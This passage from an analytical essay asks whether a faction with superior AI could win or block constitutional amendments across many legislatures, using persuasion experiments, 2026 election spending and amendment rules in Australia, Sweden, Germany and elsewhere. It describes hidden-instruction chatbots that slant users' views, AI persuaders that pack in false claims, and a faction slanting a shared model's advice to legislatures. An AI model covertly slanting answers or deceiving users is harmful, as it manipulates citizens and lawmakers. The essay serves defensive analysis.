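Language models persuade people more through conversation than through a written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The typical conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion 9.4 points towards the AI's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking with a model moved opinion 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

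The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. It would also have been less accurate, with about 30% of its factual claims wrong. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average. A faction would therefore gain little by writing a separate case for every voter, though tailoring might work better on legislators, about whom far more is public.

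Choices between candidates are harder to change. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with an AI that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Support for the AI's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, compares this with political advertising, which shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Lin and Rand's team found effects above ten points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Most voters probably knew less about psychedelics than about Trump, and many constitutional amendments would also be less familiar than a presidential candidate.

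AI is also more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for weeks and could win £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage came from fitting more factual claims, true or false, into the conversation.

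When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, had become too small to detect.

| Experiment | Participants | Shift straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US presidential election | 2,306 | 2 to 3 points | About a third after a month |
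| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 British issues | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% after a month, for one model |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | 6,923 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

This decay gives some support to the added-cost view. Legislatures vote on an amendment at different times, so unless ratification were very fast, a faction that relied on public opinion would have to persuade people again in each state as the vote there approached.

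### From opinions to actions

Legislators have more reason to worry about constituents who act than about those who only change their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. After about seven minutes with an AI, people were more likely to sign than those who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

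The AIs that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures. The AIs changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, but the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A faction with some sympathizers in every district could therefore use AI to get more of them to write, call and turn up. These would be real constituents with real views, so a legislature would have no fraud to expose.

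That is closer to the Anti-Saloon League's method than fake letters are. But signing a petition takes a minute, while the League's voters would abandon their own party's candidate over alcohol. Nobody in these experiments was asked to do anything that demanding.

### Getting people to listen

Participants in the experiments above were paid to talk about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used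 an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by about one point, which could easily be chance, although a more sensitive three-question measure detected a small effect.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income, a subject that touches on work, money and AI, but opportunities to mention it were rare. After five weeks, only a third of the users had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Four in ten users still never saw a mention. Those who did mostly saw a sentence or two in a conversation about something else, and users with more such conversations were no more persuaded. Users with the slanted assistant rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep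 using it.

The experiment doesn't test how far a determined faction could go, because the researchers deliberately kept the assistant restrained and changed only its instructions, not its training. A company willing to annoy its users could push harder, but it would also be easier to catch.

Reaching people is therefore a large part of the cost of persuasion. If a campaign got one voter in ten into a conversation as effective as the debates with AI opponents, average agreement across the state would be about 1.3 points higher at first and 0.2 points higher several months later. That could decide a close referendum, but it wouldn't get an unpopular amendment ratified in 38 states.

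The pay in the canvasser experiment gives a rough idea of how the cost of getting people's attention affects AI's advantage. AI moved opinion by about 12.8 points and canvassers by 6.9. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. The table assumes £1 for the same conversation with an AI and adds whatever the campaign must spend to get each person to talk.

| Cost of getting one person to talk | AI's effect per pound, compared with canvassers |
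|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 times as large |
| £2.80, roughly what participants earned | 17 times |
| £20 | 4.7 times |
| £100 | 2.4 times |

By the earlier vote-buying estimate, a faction with no more money than its opponents could win ratification under Article V if AI made its spending 21 times as effective. On these figures, AI exceeds that threshold only when getting people's attention costs almost nothing. The canvassers were also paid more than four times the debaters' hourly rate, which makes AI look more cost-effective by comparison. And because the comparison concerns strangers' opinions, it doesn't show that a state senator's vote can be bought at the same discount. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over human persuaders who are strangers to their audience may not hold against those the audience already knows and trusts, such as good lobbyists.

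### What the AI industry's money bought in 2026

The AI industry's political spending is the closest thing to a real-world test of whether AI companies can get their way in many places. Much of it went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, put the crypto and AI industries' combined spending on the midterms at $250 million. Most of the races they spent on were for safe seats that their candidates would have won anyway. Of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, their side lost nine. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning sides.

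*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed also lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs had changed tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties.

*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes spending by both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. In the vote-buying models, opposing spending of this kind raises the price of winning.

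Money on this scale can fund races for many state legislatures. The States Project's *2026 Election Results* (2026) reports that the group, which works to elect Democratic majorities, raised $100 million for state legislative races and was the largest funder in nearly every competitive chamber. Democrats were likely to gain six legislatures. Even if the group's money had produced all six gains, each would have cost about $17 million, and the national swing accounted for much of the result. The Anti-Saloon League spent about as much every two years, in 2010 dollars, as the group raised in total.

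Data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, did even worse with voters than the industry's candidates. On November 3, 2026, 41 local measures in ten states proposed restrictions on building them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Voters were worried about electricity costs and local control (Betz, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026) and about pollution (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

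The issue also reached state politics in Texas, where Democratic candidates at every level campaigned against data centers. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes a local organizer who thought rural counties understood the issue especially well. Democrats then won the state's lower house. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, likewise credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in important races.

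These defeats are good evidence that wealth and a stake in AI don't by themselves win elections, but weaker evidence about a faction with superior AI. AI companies can pay for a campaign without using their best systems to run it. Voters may also have been reacting to the companies themselves, and a faction could avoid that by hiding behind a more popular cause.

Dozens of towns voted the same way on data centers, largely for the same reasons, so those votes don't show that separate electorates decide independently either. Opponents probably got measures onto the ballot where they expected to win, which makes the result look more uniform than public opinion is. Even so, a faction on the popular side of such an issue would have won almost everywhere, though in this case the shared reasons happened to work against the industry.

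### Legislatures that ask the same adviser

AI could also influence many legislatures if they all rely on the same systems to read and draft texts, even without persuading anyone in the usual sense. Lawmakers have used chatbots to draft laws since at least 2023, when the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT. Its sponsor told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after the vote. In Arizona, Representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT to draft part of a 2024 law on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings.

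A hypothetical amendment with a trap in its wording shows the danger. Each legislature has the text checked, and each check has a 20% chance of missing the trap. A legislature ratifies only if its check misses the trap.

| How fifty legislatures check the text | Chance that 38 or more ratify |
|---|---|
| Each checks independently | Almost 0 |
| All use the same model | 20% |
| 25, 15 and 10 use three models with independent errors | 4% |
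| The same three models, with errors correlated at 0.56 | 13% |
| 37 use one model and 13 check independently | 19% |
| 30 use one model and 20 check independently | 0.6% |

Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.56. In the last two rows, the legislatures that check independently can stop the amendment even if the shared model misses the trap. If there are thirteen, all of them must find the trap to stop it, which happens about 5% of the time. If there are twenty, up to seven can miss the trap and the amendment still fails.

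Real legislatures would do better than this example, because the text of an amendment is public and lawyers, journalists and opponents would read it too. Anyone who found the trap could warn all fifty legislatures. Shared advice is most dangerous when it misleads through emphasis, as when a summary makes a large transfer of power sound technical, because then nobody has an obvious mistake to point to.

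Someone might also bias the adviser on purpose. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to this case than their main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and for some of them it had secret instructions to present social media favorably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. Unlike in the main experiment, these participants were already discussing the subject. An aide who asks a chatbot to explain an amendment is doing the same, and may have an hour to brief a legislator.

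No experiment of this kind has tested legislative staff, who are used to being lobbied and may be harder to mislead. Still, the finding suggests that a faction that controlled a widely used model would do better to slant the model's answers to legislatures than to raise the amendment with the public. With a single change, it could reach every legislature that used the model.

### AI on the side of the legislatures

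A chatbot's slant has to appear in its answers, so outsiders can look for it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and watch for politicized changes. A legislature could more simply ask several companies' models for the strongest objections to an amendment. It shouldn't consider only the objections that most models raise. In Kohli's test, at least one of the nine models was right on 949 of the 1,000 items, so an objection raised by only one model is worth a person's time, even though many will be false alarms.

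Detecting AI-written letters is less promising. Kreps and Kriner reported detection rates close to 90% at the time. If an office gets 1,000 letters, 100 of them written by AI, a tool that is right 90% of the time will flag 90 of the AI-written letters and also 90 from real people. Many genuine constituents now write with AI's help, so AI-written text is poor evidence of fraud. Checking that the sender exists and lives in the district would be more useful.

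Software can find copied bills, as a comparison by journalists did in 2019, but matching the text of an amendment proves nothing because every legislature votes on identical wording. The copying would be in the testimony, letters and supposed local studies, which a faction's AI could reword for each state. Each legislature sees only the material sent to it. If several pooled this material, a model that compares arguments instead of wording might detect that forty local groups were making the same case in the same order. People would still have to find out whether the groups were a fraud or part of an ordinary national campaign.

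Small, part-time legislatures could benefit most from AI. It can give a legislator with no staff a summary of the relevant court cases, a list of who gains from each clause and a record of what other states have found. But a faction could offer the same service free, so it matters who pays for the system and whether anyone at the legislature can check its output.

Voters' suspicion of political bias gives them some protection. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot changes fewer minds when people believe it is politically biased. Opponents who can show that a faction controls an AI may therefore make that AI less persuasive, but they could also use the same accusation against an honest AI.

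### Rivals with similar AI, and one faction far ahead

If both sides have good models, the measured differences in persuasiveness between them are modest. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would move opinion by 1.6 points more, and one trained with a hundred times as much by 3.2 points more. Training the same model differently could matter more. They also used a second model to pick the most persuasive replies from a small open model, which anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model of the time.

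Those models were from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 experiment with debaters included newer ones, and its AIs moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with just under 12 for the best unmodified model of the year before. The comparison is loose because the issues were different, but AI's ability to persuade seems to have improved much more slowly than its ability to write software or prove theorems. Opponents using last year's model may be only slightly less persuasive.

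Access to AI models might matter more than their quality. In Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI argued about immigration and the minimum wage in an experiment with 12,988 people. No model ever refused the task. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could change this by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If an AI company belonged to the faction, the best systems might no longer help the faction's opponents. Open models would still give them a reasonable substitute when talking to voters.

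Whether a faction far ahead in AI could win ratification depends mostly on abilities that these experiments did not test. In them, an AI had a few minutes to persuade one person on one subject. A ratification campaign also needs local knowledge and deals in 38 state capitals, which is the work that makes each added legislature expensive to win. AI agents already do long tasks in other fields, so it would be rash to assume that they can't learn this one. But no published experiment has shown them winning even one legislator's vote, and ratification would take thousands.

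A faction that far ahead might instead take power by force or through contracts, and then it would only need to block any amendment that restrained it. The petition experiments are more worrying here than the ones about opinions, because to block an amendment it wouldn't need to change anyone's mind. It would only have to find people in 13 states who already disliked the amendment, and get enough of them to call their state senators.

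## Consent from voters, later parliaments and independent institutions

A method that wins over one state legislature will probably work on others that resemble it. A constitution could instead require consent from different kinds of bodies, such as the voters, a parliament elected later, a chamber of regional governments or a court. Madison expected this to help because he thought a second chamber gives more protection the more it differs from the first.

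### Voters and the double majority

Australian voters must approve every constitutional amendment nationally and in at least four of the six states. They vote two to six months after Parliament passes the text. Before the vote, the Australian Electoral Commission sends them a leaflet with the cases for and against, so the opposing argument reaches households even if one faction dominates the campaign.

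Voters have approved only 8 of the 45 changes that federal governments have put to them, according to Kildea (2025), but 9 of the 12 that state governments proposed for their own constitutions. Federal proposals must win in enough states as well as nationally, while state proposals need only one majority, but this explains only part of the gap. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Referendum Background* counts only five federal proposals that won the national vote and lost in too many states, and the three proposals since then all lost nationally. Without the state requirement, 13 of the 45 federal proposals would have passed, or 29%, compared with 75% of state proposals.

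The national vote alone would have given the same result in 40 of 45 cases. The clearest exception was a 1977 plan to hold elections for both houses of Parliament together, which 62% of voters supported but Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania rejected. The six states vote on the same day after the same campaign, so their decisions are closely linked.

In 2023, Australia held a referendum on the Voice, a proposed permanent body to advise Parliament and the government on matters affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Polls in 2022 found a clear majority for it. The two main opposition parties then came out against it, and opponents campaigned on the slogan "If you don't know, vote no". On 14 October 2023, just over 60% voted No (Kampmark, 2023, *The Voice outcome, predictable from the start, shows the hurdle*), and all six states rejected the proposal.

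CEDA, an Australian policy group, lists agreement between the major parties as a key factor in successful referendums. In the 1967 referendum on counting Aboriginal people in the population, nobody put forward an official No case, and 90.77% voted Yes. The leader of the opposition therefore has something close to an informal veto. A faction would have to win that leader's support or persuade voters to approve the change over the leader's objections.

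The best evidence that a referendum requirement can stop a dangerous change comes from Australia in 1951. The High Court had struck down a law banning the Communist Party, so Prime Minister Robert Menzies sought a constitutional amendment to allow the ban. Early polls showed large majorities in favour, but the Labor leader, H. V. Evatt, campaigned against the amendment and voters narrowly rejected it.

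A double majority also prevents a minority of those voting from ratifying an amendment. But the 2023 slogan would work just as well against an amendment that restrained a faction, and the faction could spread it with AI that was merely good at raising doubts.

Switzerland's second majority has also seldom decided the outcome. Since 1848, only about ten proposals have won among voters but failed among the cantons. In one of these cases, in 2020, 50.7% of voters supported making companies liable for human rights abuses abroad. The double majority didn't stop a February 2014 initiative to cap migration, which 50.3% of voters approved. The Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Do citizens have the opportunity to take binding political decisions* explains that the cap conflicted with an agreement with the European Union on free movement. Parliament eventually passed a law that gave local jobseekers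 some priority but set no cap. A faction that won such a vote might likewise still need parliament to carry out the result, and one that already controlled parliament could weaken an amendment meant to restrain it.

### Two votes with an election between them

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, amends the constitution by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. According to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, the procedure is meant to allow time for reflection. The newly elected members can only adopt or reject the text. The *Report on Choosing the Date of an Election* lists Belgium, Iceland, Luxembourg, Montenegro and the Netherlands as countries where an amendment requires the dissolution of parliament, which gives voters an indirect say.

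The intervening election is a serious obstacle for a faction with a narrow majority. Three of the five Swedish elections from 2006 to 2022 changed which side governed. Swedish parties have usually sought broad agreement on constitutional changes, so the election has rarely been the only safeguard.

Hungary had no such delay. The Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 with 53% of the vote and passed a new constitution about a year later. Ruotsi's *Defending Democracy* recounts how a lower retirement age then forced out more than 250 judges. A Swedish-style rule would have delayed the constitution until the next election, in 2014. By then Fidesz had rewritten the election law, and it won two-thirds of the seats again with 45% of the vote. An intervening election protects much less if the first majority can change the election rules.

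The delay can also be short. The Riksdag first approved an amendment on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association on 20 May 2026 and adopted it 175 days later, on 11 November, according to its *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). The amendment made abortion a constitutional right, but also allowed laws to strip some dual nationals of their citizenship and to restrict criminal associations. New members who wanted only the right to abortion could not rewrite the text.

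Voters may not notice a pending constitutional change. Oscarsson (2007), in *Medborgare och riksdagsledamöter tycker om demokratins spelregler*, writes that constitutional questions rank very low in Swedish campaigns and that voters mostly don't know the parties' positions on them. In a 2006 survey, close to 35% of respondents called several proposed changes to the democratic system "neither good nor bad". Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, thought the public had so little interest in these questions that any attempt to mobilize people would fail.

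If voters ignore an amendment, the election shows only whether its sponsors are popular for other reasons, such as their positions on taxes, health care and crime. The new members then decide on the amendment. The election still offers some protection against a faction with persuasive AI, because a general election may be harder to sway than a referendum on an obscure text. In experiments by Lin, Rand and colleagues, a chatbot changed opinion on an unfamiliar ballot measure far more than it changed support for a presidential candidate.

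In November 2026, Swedish parties were still negotiating over who would govern when the Riksdag took its final votes on constitutional amendments. One amendment lets the government activate emergency powers in a severe peacetime crisis if it clearly can't wait for parliament, though it must then submit the decision for review. It passed by 322 votes to 21 (Teige, 2026, *Who Holds Power in a Swedish Crisis?*). Johansson (2026) reports in *Ja till ändring av grundlagen* that critics warned it could open the way to abuse of power. The blogger Brandt (2026) complained in *The severe attacks on the Swedish constitution the last week* that the negotiations had overshadowed the debate. The lopsided vote shows that the parties broadly agreed on the amendment, and the two-vote rule isn't designed to stop changes with such broad support.

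Another amendment makes the rule itself stricter. From April 2027, the second vote will need two-thirds of all 349 members, or 233, instead of a simple majority of those voting. The first vote will normally have to be held at least four months before the election. The abortion amendment would have missed that deadline by about a week. The Sweden Democrats opposed the stricter rule and tried to put it to a referendum, which needs the votes of a third of the members, but they got 70 of the required 117, according to the Riksdag (2025). Under the new rule, 117 members can block an amendment, and no party has that many seats.

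Ruotsi (2025), in *Political Consensus in the Balance*, reports that several critics wanted the two-thirds requirement to apply only to the most important clauses, because it will also make minor technical changes harder. The Swedish jurist Hirschfeldt, in *Konstitutionella reformfrågor*, warns against relying too much on stronger constitutional rules to defend democracy. Hungary's experience supports this warning, since a two-thirds requirement did not stop Fidesz.

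### Germany's chamber of state governments

Germany's Bundesrat needs 46 of its 69 votes to approve an amendment. Each Land must cast all its votes the same way, and most Land governments are coalitions whose partners usually agree in advance that the Land will abstain if they disagree. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because only votes in favour count towards the 46. A small coalition party can therefore withhold all of a Land's votes, and parties that oppose an amendment can block it if they belong to governments that together hold 24 votes.

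In March 2025 the Bundesrat approved, with 53 votes, an amendment that loosened limits on borrowing for defence and allowed a €500 billion infrastructure fund. Brandenburg, Thuringia, Saxony-Anhalt and Rhineland-Palatinate abstained, and each had a small coalition partner that opposed the change. If two more Länder of the same size had abstained, the amendment would have failed. The federal parties had given the Länder €100 billion of the fund and more freedom to borrow. A faction with money to offer could win consent in the same way, as it could with Nigeria's governors.

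The Länder hold elections on different dates, so a national swing takes years to reach all their governments. But the same national parties run in nearly all the Länder, and a coalition that includes the main parties can often get enough votes in both chambers to amend the constitution.

Under Sweden's rule, the newly elected Bundestag would have had the final vote on the amendment. Germans had elected a new Bundestag in February 2025, but the outgoing members passed the amendment days before the new ones took their seats. In the new Bundestag, two parties outside the agreement, the AfD and the Left, held just over a third of the seats, enough to block an amendment if they voted together.

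### Courts and other reviewing institutions

A court that must approve a constitutional text can reject it for reasons unrelated to its popularity. When South Africa replaced apartheid's constitution, the Constitutional Court had to certify that the new text met 34 principles. The parties had agreed on these principles beforehand, without knowing which clauses would fail. The court refused to certify the text in September 1996, partly because it would have been too easy to amend. The elected assembly made changes, and the court approved them that December.

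Most reviewing bodies have less power. Sweden's Council on Legislation, made up of current and retired senior judges, gives opinions that the Riksdag may ignore. The 2026 reform requires the council to review amendments on fundamental rights. The government refused to extend this to all amendments, arguing that clauses on the allocation of power result mainly from political negotiation. The judge Anders Eka says the same reasoning lay behind the older rule, which exempted the main constitutional law from review altogether. The new requirement therefore leaves out the clauses a faction would most want to change, such as those on how much power the government has.

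In Ukraine, a compulsory review meant to restrain politicians helped a president gain power without a new amendment. Parliament can't vote on a constitutional amendment without an opinion from the Constitutional Court. In 2004 parliament moved powers from the president to itself without getting a new opinion on the final text. In 2010, after Viktor Yanukovych became president, the court struck the amendment down for that reason, which gave the president the old powers back. Four of the court's 18 judges had left and been replaced shortly before the ruling.

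Under Ukraine's rules, the president, parliament and an assembly of judges each chose six of the court's 18 judges. Dividing appointments helps only if the people making them stay independent of one another. A faction that controlled the presidency and parliament could choose two-thirds of the judges on such a court. Requiring the court's consent would then add no obstacle to the faction's own amendments, and the faction could also use the court to block amendments against it.

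Sweden's reform protects against capture of the courts better than its limited review might suggest. It fixes the size of each of the two highest courts at between 12 and 20 judges. A government could therefore add at most eight judges to a court of 12, too few to form a majority. The government also needs a request from the court before appointing any judges, and changes to the retirement age don't apply to judges already in office. But a faction that stayed in power for many years could still replace judges as they retired, unless the body proposing new ones remained independent.

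Protection against dismissal also matters. Sweden's parliamentary ombudsmen investigate complaints about public authorities. From January 2027, removing one will require three-quarters of the votes cast and the support of more than half of all members of parliament (Karpmyr 2026, *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*). By contrast, an American president can dismiss the Archivist without anyone's consent.

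### Rules for AI chips that several states must approve

One proposal would extend the requirement for multiple consents to AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a built-in security processor that could verify how a chip is used and enforce rules on it. States could agree, for example, on safety rules for training powerful models. The processor's software would contain the rules, so changing them would require a software update.

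In the simplest version, every member of a small group of approvers must sign each update with its own cryptographic key. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and manufacturers would build their public keys into the processor. Each approver could veto any change. The main alternative is a k-of-n vote, in which an update needs k of n votes. If there are ten votes and an update needs seven, any four can block it. (Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block as n − k, which would be three here. But three refusals still leave the seven votes the update needs, so blocking takes n − k + 1.)

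Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto because a supermajority could otherwise collude against one of them. For example, it might slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or press the leading country to share its technology. A veto protects against this, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks block every new safety rule. A k-of-n vote avoids that problem and lets a supermajority act against one state that is becoming too powerful. States might accept such a vote if they were unsure which of them would become too powerful. Buchanan and Tullock used the same reasoning for choosing a voting rule in advance.

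Vetoing a constitutional amendment leaves the existing constitution in force, but vetoing a chip update could eventually lock the chip, because each update would expire, perhaps after three months. An approver could therefore refuse to sign until it got what it wanted. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules. With three approvers, though, two could then withhold an extension to put pressure on the third. Alternatively, expired chips could fall back on basic rules that still allow ordinary uses. This would make a k-of-n vote easier to accept, but it would be hard to build at first.

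All the approvers would also depend on the same hardware, and a hidden flaw in it could let one of them evade the rules without anyone's signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival groups of states could each make a security processor, and that the chip would work only if the two processors agreed. This hardware check fails if the rivals collude or if both processors contain the same flaw.

### Ten similar legislatures or four different bodies

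Suppose a country is choosing between two amendment rules. One requires consent from all ten state legislatures, and the other requires it from the four bodies in the table.

| Body | Who chooses its members | When it decides | Where it gets advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | A panel made up mainly of judges | Before parliament first votes | Its own lawyers |
| Chamber of state governments | Voters in each state, on different dates | After parliament's first vote | State civil services |
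| Voters, with a double majority | No one | At a separate referendum | Parties, news and an official leaflet |
| Newly elected parliament | Voters nationally | After the next general election | Its own research staff |

The ten legislatures have the same two parties, hold elections on the same day, and use the same drafting service and AI model to examine amendments. One party could win all ten in a landslide, and a flaw in the shared advice could mislead all of them.

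The four bodies are also linked to one another. The party that wins the general election may also run most of the states. Voters and politicians follow the same news, and an emergency could sway all of them, as the First World War helped Prohibition pass. The court is independent of the others only as long as the panel that chooses its judges is. All four might also come to rely on one company's AI.

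The next table assumes that each body approves a faction's amendment 58% of the time. It varies how often one shared cause makes every body approve, and treats the bodies as independent the rest of the time. The figures are invented, but they show how the number of bodies and the links between them together affect the amendment's chance of passing.

| How often a shared cause wins every body | Chance all ten legislatures approve | Chance all four bodies approve |
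|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.4% | 11% |
| 5% of the time | 5% | 14% |
| 15% of the time | 15% | 21% |
| 30% of the time | 30% | 32% |

Ten legislatures protect better than four different kinds of bodies if the links within each group are equally strong. The four protect better only if their differences make it much less common for a shared cause to win them all over. Suppose a shared cause wins over all ten legislatures 30% of the time but all four bodies only 5% of the time. The faction's chance of getting every approval it needs is then about 30% with the ten and 14% with the four. By the effective-number formula, the ten count as about 2.6 independent bodies and the four as about 3.6. If the shared cause wins over the legislatures only 15% of the time, the two groups protect about equally well.

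The comparison changes if the faction already has power and wants to block an amendment against it. Suppose it has a 20% chance of controlling any given body. If the ten legislatures always move together, it has a 20% chance of blocking the amendment. If the four different bodies are independent, it has a 59% chance of controlling at least one, which is enough to block the amendment. With ten independent legislatures, the chance is 89%.
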